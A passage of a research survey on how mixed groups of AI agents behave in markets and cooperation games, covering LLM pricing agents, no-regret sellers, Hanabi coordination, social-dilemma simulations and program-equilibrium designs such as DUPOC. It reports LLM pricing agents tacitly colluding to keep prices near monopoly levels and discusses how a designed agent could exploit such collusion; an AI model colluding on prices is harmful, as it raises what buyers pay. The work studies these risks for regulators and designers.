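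These differences between mixtures are suggestive, but with 20 runs they could easily be due to chance. None of the seven mixing effects is significant in Lee's main test after correction for testing several mixtures at once, although the effect of mixing all four models passes a second test. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed sign between Lee's two batches of runs, from −0.30 in the first to +0.43 in the second.

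GPT agents usually kept prices from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. The GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards the others' prices, and the other agents responded, so prices kept changing. Unsettled prices could still be high. Markets with Gemini and GPT averaged 2.06, about the monopoly price.

### Who keeps the profit

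In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller that charges 0.06 less sells exp(0.06 / 0.25) times as much, or 27% more. It earns 7% less on each unit, so its profit is about 18% higher. The profit gap in the actual runs was slightly larger, with an index of 0.87 for the DeepSeek agents and 0.59 for the Gemini agents. In a market with only DeepSeek agents, their index was just 0.24, so they gained a great deal from the Gemini agents' high prices.

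The economic theory of price leadership describes the same pattern among firms, in which the leader keeps its price high and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less. The price gap between the agents lasted because the Gemini agents rarely responded to it. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%.

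In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek there, at 0.16 and 0.12. If firms could choose their models strategically, as in the meta-games of the previous section, each might prefer to follow and let a rival lead.

The slow responses also suggest that something other than punishment held these prices up. The patience condition assumes that an undercut brings retaliation. As long as the other three sellers in Lee's market do not react, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. Collusion that survives among four off-the-shelf models could therefore be easy for an agent designed for that purpose to exploit. Lee did not test such an agent, and the other sellers might respond more strongly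 to large undercuts than to the small ones these models usually made.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, while Lee concludes that difference alone does not reduce it. Much of this disagreement comes from their different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare a mixed market with a pair of the more collusive agents, while Lee compares it with the average of the markets that each model forms with its own copies.

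By Lee's standard, unequal patience had almost no effect in the other study. Two patient models raised prices by 22% and two short-sighted ones by 0%, an average of 11%, while the mixed pair raised them by 10%. Replacing a patient agent with a short-sighted one therefore lowered the price by about as much as averaging the two types would predict. By the standard of Keppo and colleagues, however, adding DeepSeek to a Claude market removed much of the collusion, lowering the index from 0.79 to 0.33. Gemini and Claude together were more collusive than either model's own market, which is evidence against fragility by both standards.

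The studies also differed in what they varied. Keppo and colleagues got their clearest reductions by changing an agent's goal or its data, which Lee held constant. When they changed only the size of the model, prices stayed high. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, covered in a later section, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

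The number of different models in a market is therefore a poor guide to its prices. Two firms that buy from different vendors may still give their agents the same goal and data. A regulator would learn more from what each agent maximises, what it can observe and how it responds to a rival's price cut.

### One seller with a no-regret algorithm

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts from algorithms that form an equilibrium, whereas both experiments above used ready-made agents that didn't have to be part of one. The market is the same as in the previous section, where the cheapest seller makes all the sales at a price of at most 1, but with N sellers instead of two. One seller then switches to a no-regret algorithm, which Collina and colleagues use to model a person who sets prices by hand.

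If the sellers originally share the profits equally, the argument runs as follows:

1. Total profit is at most 1 a round, so each seller earns at most 1/N.
2. The original algorithms were in equilibrium, so the seller that switches cannot earn more than 1/N afterwards either.
3. A no-regret seller earns at least about as much as it would have earned at any fixed price p. That amount is p times the share of rounds in which every rival charged more than p, so this share can be at most 1/(Np).
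4. Adding up these limits over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the rivals' lowest price, and therefore the price buyers pay, averages at most (1 + ln N) / N.

This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.60 with four, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. One deviating seller therefore guarantees low prices only in a large market. This is consistent with the two-seller result in the previous section, where a no-regret seller and a well-chosen partner kept the average price at 0.74.

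The price can also fall much further than the limit requires. Suppose all sellers charge 1 and threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts. A no-regret seller soon tries a lower price, the others carry out the threat, and the price falls to 0. If they had threatened to charge 1/N instead, the threat would still deter undercutting in equilibrium, and the price would fall only to about 1/N.

When profits are unequal, a limit of the same order holds for any seller that earns no more than the median, but it can fail for the most profitable one. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which one seller charges slightly less than the rest and makes all the sales, while the others hold back from cutting their prices because they threaten one another. If that seller switches to a no-regret algorithm, it keeps charging almost the same price and the collusion continues. Collina and colleagues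 therefore suggest that an auditor looking for collusion should not concentrate only on the most profitable sellers (a later section covers regret audits).

If M sellers switch, the price is at most about M / e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do and even if they were not in equilibrium. This bound is 0.74 for two switching sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The guarantee for a single seller depends on the other sellers keeping their existing algorithms. If the others can form a new equilibrium that takes the no-regret seller into account, the price can stay near 1 however many sellers there are, because they no longer have to hold that seller's profit down. Agents that adapt to their rivals while deployed, as language models can, may be closer to this case. The Gemini agents' tolerance of slightly cheaper rivals looks like a crude version of such an equilibrium, though Lee's experiment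 doesn't show that they had worked one out.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from the German retail petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt, lasting changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Stations might have adopted it because their margins were already changing, so the researchers used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

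In the 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. A later version of the abstract, which Harrington (2024) quotes, reports the same pattern in areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

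The software had no effect on margins at monopoly stations, which should also have benefited if it had raised margins simply by predicting demand better. The results therefore suggest that competition weakened between the adopters, and that one station without the software was enough to prevent this weakening.

It is less clear what the petrol-station estimates imply about differently built algorithms, because they compare stations with and without software, not stations with different software. Harrington notes that many German stations adopted the same product, from a2i Systems, so some local competitors may have been running the same program. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article based on the petrol-station study, raise the concern that a shared supplier could coordinate the firms that use its software. The estimates cannot show whether margins would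 also have risen if the two stations had bought from different suppliers.

### What laboratory markets leave out

The experiments with language models gave all sellers the same costs, one product each and constant demand. Most agents also saw every rival's exact price after each round. Real sellers have to work out whether a drop in sales came from a rival's price cut or from something else, and a mistaken guess can start a price war or let an undercut go unpunished. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that if collusion fails to appear in these simple markets, it is even less likely in complicated ones. They also point out that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, although it is the most common algorithm in this research. In one study they cite, policies that had learned to collude in a simulator stopped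 colluding when researchers moved them to a different market.

The studies also leave out what happens over longer periods. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds, so their results do not show how long a high price would have lasted. Lee's runs covered 200 rounds, or just over two days for a seller that changes its price every 15 minutes. Over a longer period, an owner who noticed falling sales could rewrite the prompt or replace the model, and new sellers could enter the market.

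A provider can also update a model without any seller deciding to change it. Lee could not rule this out even between two batches of runs on consecutive days. In a real market, such an update would simultaneously change every agent running on the model, and neither study tested whether collusion would survive it.

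## Mixed groups of AI models in games of cooperation

Unlike rival sellers, who can each gain by undercutting the others, agents with exactly the same goal have no such reason to deviate. A group of them can still fail if its members learned different conventions, as when the language models in the first section disagreed on whether the same light meant a cat or a dog.

### Separately trained partners in Hanabi

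Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and the game ends after three mistakes. A player can use a turn to give a hint, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Regular partners can also attach extra meanings to their hints.

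*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) trained 12 agents with one learning method, varying only the random seed and neural network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

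Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that avoid such failures. Designers can agree on a training method beforehand but not on strategies, and the trained agents then meet with no chance to adapt. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine, because it can always match itself. Two such agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out without prior agreement, and they score 0.9 every time if both choose it.

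Other-Play leads agents to the tenth lever by randomly relabelling the game for each agent during training. In Hanabi it shuffles the colours, so agents cannot give a hint about blue a meaning that a hint about red lacks. This raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07.

Ad hoc teamwork is a broader problem than zero-shot coordination. An agent joins partners of any design and has to learn about them during play. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. Firms that develop agents independently are more likely to face ad hoc teamwork than zero-shot coordination, because their agents, unlike those of Wolski and colleagues, may not share a training method.

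An agent that scores well with separately trained agents from the same method may still score poorly with other partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two agents. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents from other random seeds but 9.15 with people, while the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people. This was a small test, and *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers still rarely check whether cross-play rankings predict how well agents coordinate with people.

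### Language models as teammates

Language models play Hanabi less well than specialised agents, but they may lose less when they change partners. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, which newer ones have since replaced. The best scored about 15 points. When two different models played together, their score fell between the scores that each achieved with its own copies. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair this way and call the result preliminary. One possible reason for the smooth result is that language models give hints mostly at face value, and so have fewer private conventions to lose. (Scores from different Hanabi papers are not always comparable. Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after a third mistake, while *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) gives it zero.)

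The pattern does not hold in every game. *GPTNT* (2026) uses a video game in which a Defuser sees a bomb and an Expert has the manual, so the two have to talk. Success rates ranged from 6.4% to 40.9% depending on the pair of models. As Defuser, Sonnet succeeded in 39.1% of missions with a copy of itself, 40.9% with Gemini, and 20.9% to 32.7% with the other models. Qwen did badly as Defuser even with a strong Expert. A single self-play score for each model would hide these differences, because it does not cover the range of roles and partners that the model will meet.

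Faulty teammates cause larger losses. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores each model only on tasks it can complete alone, then has a teammate create a problem. Every model's score fell, by between 20.2 points (Gemini 4 Argon) and 46.6 points (DeepSeek V4 Pro). DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored below V4.1 Flash from the same developer, so the most capable model is not necessarily the best teammate.

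### Invasion and evolutionary stability

When interests conflict, an agent can understand its partners perfectly and still do badly against them. Suppose many people use agents and gradually switch to whichever type earns the most. A type that does well among its own copies can then lose ground to a newcomer that earns more against it than its copies earn against each other, which game theorists call invasion.

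John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the standard test in 1973. Let E(x, y) be the payoff to an agent of type x when it meets type y. Type S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other type T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S),

or

E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

While T is rare, almost everyone's partner is S, so whether S or T does better usually depends on which is larger, E(S, S) or E(T, S). If those payoffs are equal, it depends on how well each does in the rare encounters with T.

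In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent that always plays A earns 0.5 with its copies, but a newcomer that plays B earns 0.8 against it, so the cooperative type is not stable. A type that always plays B is stable, because it earns 0.2 with its copies and a newcomer that plays A earns 0 against it. If a share x of the population plays A, those agents average 0.5x and the others average 0.2 + 0.6x, which is higher at every x. The population therefore shifts towards B, and welfare per pair falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The first newcomers to play B gain, but once everyone plays B, each agent earns 0.2, less than the 0.5 that cooperators earned at the start.

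Repeating the game helps a population resist some newcomers. Over ten rounds, two agents that follow the unforgiving GRIM rule earn 5.0 each. An agent that always plays B earns only 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.6 against GRIM, so it cannot invade. But an agent that follows GRIM for nine rounds and plays B in the tenth earns 9 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 5.3, so it can invade. Once this strategy is common, a newcomer that switches to B one round earlier can invade. An agent that always plays A earns 5.0 against GRIM, the same as GRIM does, so it can spread by chance and leave the population open to exploitation.

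### Strategies written by three models

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated invasion among strategies that language models had written. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group ("Collective") and half for one that served the agent itself ("Selfish"). This produced 9,216 strategies for three games of 20 rounds, in which each agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round:

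- In the public goods game, an agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the n players.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. An agent that does not contribute keeps 1 as well.
- In the common pool game, agents harvest a shared resource either lightly or heavily. If everyone harvests heavily in one round, the resource is gone for good.

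Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's own Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, because its Selfish strategies cooperated more often. In the common pool game, Gemini did well with every mixture in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 even its Collective strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare. Groups made up of only Claude's or only GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size.

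They then let all the models' strategies compete in a population of 512 simulated users. In each generation, every user played in four games and compared its payoff with another random user's. The higher the other's payoff, the more likely the user was to adopt the other's model and attitude. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare scores range from 0%, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

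| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, how well strategies did among their own kind was a misleading guide to how they would do in a mixed population. GPT's Selfish strategies produced nearly the worst possible welfare in groups of their own kind, yet in groups of 64 they ended up with 65% of the population. Gemini's Selfish strategies sustained good welfare among themselves but ended up with 16%.

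Small groups protected cooperation because cooperators sometimes met only each other. If half the population is Collective, one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, and its members earn a lot. This practically never happens in a group of 64. Contributors also lost more in larger groups. A player who contributes 1 gets back 2/n from that contribution, where n is the group size, so the net loss is 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. The effect of group size might be smaller if this loss were held constant.

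Willis and colleagues report that the exact results depend on how strongly users favour higher payoffs, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. Real users might also stay with a familiar model, or pay attention to more than payoffs. (A later section covers mechanisms that might sustain cooperation in such populations.)

### Five models in a collective-risk game

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language models chose each move during play instead of following a strategy fixed in code beforehand. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining units. Otherwise, they all lose them with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The group does best to contribute exactly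 120 units in total if p is above 50%, and nothing if p is below 50%.

The table shows how each model did with five copies of itself, averaged over 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1. The best possible payoff is 25.5. The last two columns show how much the model contributed in games with five scripted partners after the outcome was certain, when contributing could only waste its money.

| Model | Target reached with copies | Payoff with copies | Wasted beside partners who always give 0 | Wasted beside partners who always give 4 |
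|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

In groups made up of copies of one model, every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Every model except GPT also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing protected nothing. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups narrowly missed the target. Grok's groups reached the target early and kept contributing.

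To test whether models adjust to their partners, each model played with scripted partners that always gave 0, 2 or 4, or that copied the group's average. Across the partners that gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while the level of risk explained very little. These models adjusted to their partners, but seldom in the way that maximized their payoff. With partners that always gave 0, the group could not reach the target, yet Qwen still contributed about 30 units, more than the 20 it gave with the most generous partners. GPT came closest to the best response with generous partners, giving 4.5 units when 0 was optimal. Only 186 of the 1,000 scripted games were optimal from start to finish, and in all of them the best choice happened to be the equal share.

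### Two models at one table

Huynh and colleagues also tested every pair of models in mixed groups, over 1,500 games. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A group that aims for exactly 120 will miss the target if a player stops contributing in the last round.

At a risk of 90%, this last-round saving hurts everyone, including Qwen. If all six players contribute 20, each keeps 20. If Qwen contributes only 18, the pool reaches only 118, and the expected payoffs fall to 2.0 for each Gemini agent and 2.2 for Qwen. Even at a risk of 10%, Qwen's expected payoff would be only 19.8, so its saving is a mistake rather than successful exploitation of the other players.

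Groups of Claude agents coped better with a Qwen partner because they contributed slightly more than the target required. In self-play, each Claude agent contributed about 20.9 units, for a group total of about 125. With one Qwen agent contributing 18, the total would still be about 122, enough to meet the target. The excess therefore offsets Qwen's smaller contribution, although in self-play it looks slightly wasteful and Gemini's exact total looks better. A tester who recorded how far each group exceeded the target, as well as whether it reached it, could have predicted which group would tolerate a shortfall.

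Grok gave up much more to protect its groups. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was usually enough for the group to reach the target, but the Grok agent contributed most of its savings. Other models contributed less when grouped with Grok. GPT, for example, contributed only 10.5 units beside five Grok agents, about half its usual amount. Everyone in such groups therefore gains at the expense of Grok's owner.

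Simulated imitation among the five models favored different models in small and large populations. When the population was a single table of six, Qwen did best at every risk level tested, because a player that contributes less than its tablemates always earns more than they do (2.2 rather than 2.0 in the example above). At a risk of 90%, groups of models selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups chosen at random. With a population of 30, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, because many Gemini agents sat at tables without Qwen and earned 20, while Qwen agents kept causing their own tables to miss the target.

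Willis and colleagues found that cooperation did worse in larger groups, which is compatible with this result because they enlarged the group that plays each game and kept the population at 512. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept six players in each game. A large population with small groups gives cooperators the best chance, because a harmful type bears more of the damage it causes.

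### A network with random neighbours

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave like the people in an earlier experiment when hundreds of agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Nine open-weight models each played only with their own copies on a grid of 625 agents, and their levels of cooperation differed greatly. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, cooperating 29% of the time compared with 37% for people.

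Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced 20% of the Llama agents with agents that chose at random, because some of the human players may have done so. Cooperation still fell early and then levelled off. Because cooperation was already low and a random agent cooperates half the time, more often than Llama did, this result does not establish that cooperation is robust to random agents. The test was not meant to answer that question.

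The Llama agents may have cooperated less beside random neighbours. If their behaviour had not changed, adding the random agents would have raised average cooperation on the grid from 29% to about 33%, closer to the human level. Instead, the average gap between the simulation and the human data widened slightly, from 0.083 to 0.093. This comparison comes from single runs, so the change may be due to chance.

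### Whether simple games exaggerate the differences

The collective-risk experiment gives some support to the idea that these differences come more from the prompts than from the models. At zero risk, Claude contributed 20.9 units and GPT contributed nothing, but both contributed almost nothing when Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own cash mattered. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups then reached the target. All the games that mixed two models used the original prompt, so a Qwen agent might not spoil a Gemini group under different instructions.

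A new prompt can also widen the differences between models. Under the original prompt, every model except Grok contributed between 18 and 21 units on average. When the prompt stated the cash goal and the risk was 10%, Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20, while GPT dropped to 7.7 and Qwen to 6.4.

Other features of a prompt matter too. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three older models play in English and Vietnamese, and concluded that the language sometimes mattered as much as the model. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that telling their agents that their neighbours were human substantially changed the agents' behaviour. Agents that know they are playing with other programs might cooperate more or less than these did.

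Sensitivity to prompts is a good reason not to label one company's model cooperative and another's disruptive, but a weaker reason to expect mixed groups to be safe. The prompt is part of an agent's architecture, and firms that buy the same model will write different prompts for it. If a few words can make a reliable partner withhold the last payment, a group of agents built on the same model may be less uniform than it looks.

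The simplicity of the games is a more serious limitation. The agents in the social dilemmas could not talk to each other, and Willis and colleagues' agents could not see who had defected. Communication might have let a group warn a partner that it was 2 units short. But the models in *GPTNT* could talk throughout the game, and a change of partner still cut Sonnet's success rate by up to half. The social dilemmas also used mostly small, inexpensive models. Stronger models might reason better about the last round, although Huynh and colleagues chose theirs because firms would plausibly deploy such models in large numbers.

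## Agents that can read each other's code

In the collective-risk games of the previous section, a model could only guess what its partners would contribute. Agents that could read each other's programs before acting would not have to guess, and could cooperate even in a single round. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the main concept in 2004, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016).

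Each designer submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. Let p₁(p₂) be the action that program p₁ chooses after reading p₂. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if, for every other program p′ that player 1 could submit,

u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(p′(p₂), p₂(p′)),

and the same holds for player 2. The program p′ appears twice on the right because player 2's program reads it. A designer who submits a different program may therefore also change what the other player does, which is impossible in the ordinary one-round game.

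### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program plays A if the other program's code is identical to its own, and B otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988). In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two copies earn 0.5 each. If one designer submits a different program, the other program plays B and that designer earns at most 0.2, so nobody gains by deviating. This works without future rounds, so the players' patience doesn't matter.

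However, both designers must submit exactly the same text. Critch points out that such a program defects against a copy of itself with one added comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two such programs also defect against each other if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Each player then earns 0.2, and welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.4 because of an otherwise harmless difference.

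This fragility helps customers when the players are two sellers with the same pricing software. The sellers could use copy-matching to hold a monopoly price without threatening later punishment, but the arrangement would fail as soon as one installed an update before the other.

### Cooperating on proof

A more tolerant program can check what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study one such program, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. DUPOC searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

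A sound proof system proves only true statements, so DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects. If its partner's software can only play B, DUPOC plays B too and gets 0.2, while the forgiving rule from the first section kept returning to A and averaged 0.13.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two copies would do, and around 95% said that both proof searches would run out.

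The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove, about some statement, that if the statement has a proof then it is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. "Both copies of DUPOC cooperate" is such a statement, because a short enough proof of it would cause both copies to cooperate. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

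1. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. One can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and the two together prove that both programs cooperate.
3. This is what the programs are searching for, so they find it and cooperate. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
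4. The conclusion of step 3 is Ψ itself, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of Ψ. It follows that both programs cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which guarantees cooperation once the limit is large enough. It also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Roughly, any two programs cooperate if each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, always cooperates when it finds one, and has a search limit that grows with the length of the other's code. Their designers can use different programming languages and need not have met.

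This is much better robustness than copy-matching provides, but it favours agents with simple code. Critch and colleagues note that DUPOC defects against a program that would cooperate if the program's code is too tangled for it to analyse. The search is also slow, because the time needed to check every possible string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. However, the order of the search doesn't matter, so designers who expect their programs to meet DUPOC could have them try a known proof first.

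A program that seems generous may still defect against a copy of itself. CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its partner will defect, so it never exploits a partner that cooperates. Yet two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because a proof that both will defect is self-fulfilling.

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled this for the proof system they constructed. CUPOD is DUPOC with cooperation and defection swapped, and in this system the same swap turns every proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC gets 0.8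 and CUPOD gets 0.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also find out what the other will do by running it. But two programs that simulate each other never finish, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

When two of these simulators play each other, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. With ε = 0.1, the simulation ends after ten levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both players always cooperate.

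An agent that always plays B against this simulator gets 0.8 in 10% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, an average of 0.26, well below the 0.5 it would get by cooperating. The simulator gets 0.18, slightly less than the 0.2 that DUPOC would get. A larger ε shortens the chain but makes cooperation unconditional more often, which makes defection more tempting. With these payoffs, the pair remains an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 0.4.

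### Which designs cooperate with each other

Two designers might both want tolerant programs but choose different ones. Oesterheld examined whether such programs still cooperate with each other, using DUPOC, the simulator, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. The second condition lets PrudentBot get 0.8 against agents that always cooperate, where DUPOC would get 0.5.

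Oesterheld found that any two of these four designs cooperate and form an equilibrium, under mild conditions on their settings. For example, if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. Since the existence of such a proof would imply that the simulator cooperates, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

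A small mismatch can still lead both agents to defect. With ε = 0.1, the simulator cooperates with an unconditional defector 10% of the time. For the two agents to cooperate, PrudentBot must therefore accept a 90% probability of defection as good enough. If its designer requires 95%, PrudentBot defects, and the simulator copies it nine times out of ten.

Oesterheld's note mostly sets aside limits on proof length, but these limits matter for PrudentBot. To show that DUPOC would defect against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC's search would fail. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this proof may be longer than the search limit, and whether it is remains an open problem in logic. If it is, PrudentBot defects even against its own copies.

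The table gives the outcomes for programs with large enough search limits.

| Pair | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Copy-matching program and an exact copy | Both cooperate |
| Copy-matching program and an edited copy | Both defect |
| Copy-matching program and DUPOC | Both defect |
| Any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC and the simulator, including copies | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot and the simulator | Both cooperate if PrudentBot's required probability is at most 1 − ε |
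| PrudentBot and DUPOC, CIMCIC or its own copy | Both cooperate with unlimited proofs; unknown with limited ones |
| CUPOD and its own copy | Both defect |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, and unconditional cooperators and defectors. Programs with above-average payoffs spread through the population. All 1,000 populations, each with a random starting mix, ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one.

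Readable code also lets an agent single out one design for bad treatment. Duclaux and colleagues added a program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, and a similar one that targets CUPOD. The first program gives an unconditional defector a better payoff than it gives DUPOC. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell only slightly, to 97.5%, but defection still dominated some of the others at the end of a very long simulation.

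### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Agents may not need to see each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and co-authors let each agent see only a number measuring how different the two agents are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that both came from the same code base.

In the main example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent has a threshold and observes the gap between the two thresholds plus independent random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the observed value is no larger than its own threshold.

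If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect occasionally, the thresholds now differ by 0.1. Player 1 then defects 20% of the time, but player 2 also sees a larger difference and defects 10% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.2 × 1 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from player 2's, so its average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Player 1 does worse by deviating because the deviation makes it visibly less similar to player 2.

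This only works if the partner's cooperation is valuable enough. With the payoffs from the first section, the same change would raise player 1's average from 0.5 to 0.508, so thresholds of 1 would not be an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium in both games.

The paper's main theorem shows that, for any outcome in which each player gets at least its security level (the payoff it can guarantee itself), some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. In principle, then, one number can support every outcome that full access to code can. But the measure used in the proof is 0 if the other agent has exactly the prescribed policy and 1 otherwise. This is again copy-matching, with a mediator making the comparison, so the theorem does not guarantee tolerance of harmless differences.

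A graded measure, like the one in the example, is more tolerant and may also help designers settle on the same equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that for some symmetric games and reasonable measures, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. In these games, each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. This is true of the example above but not of the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma.

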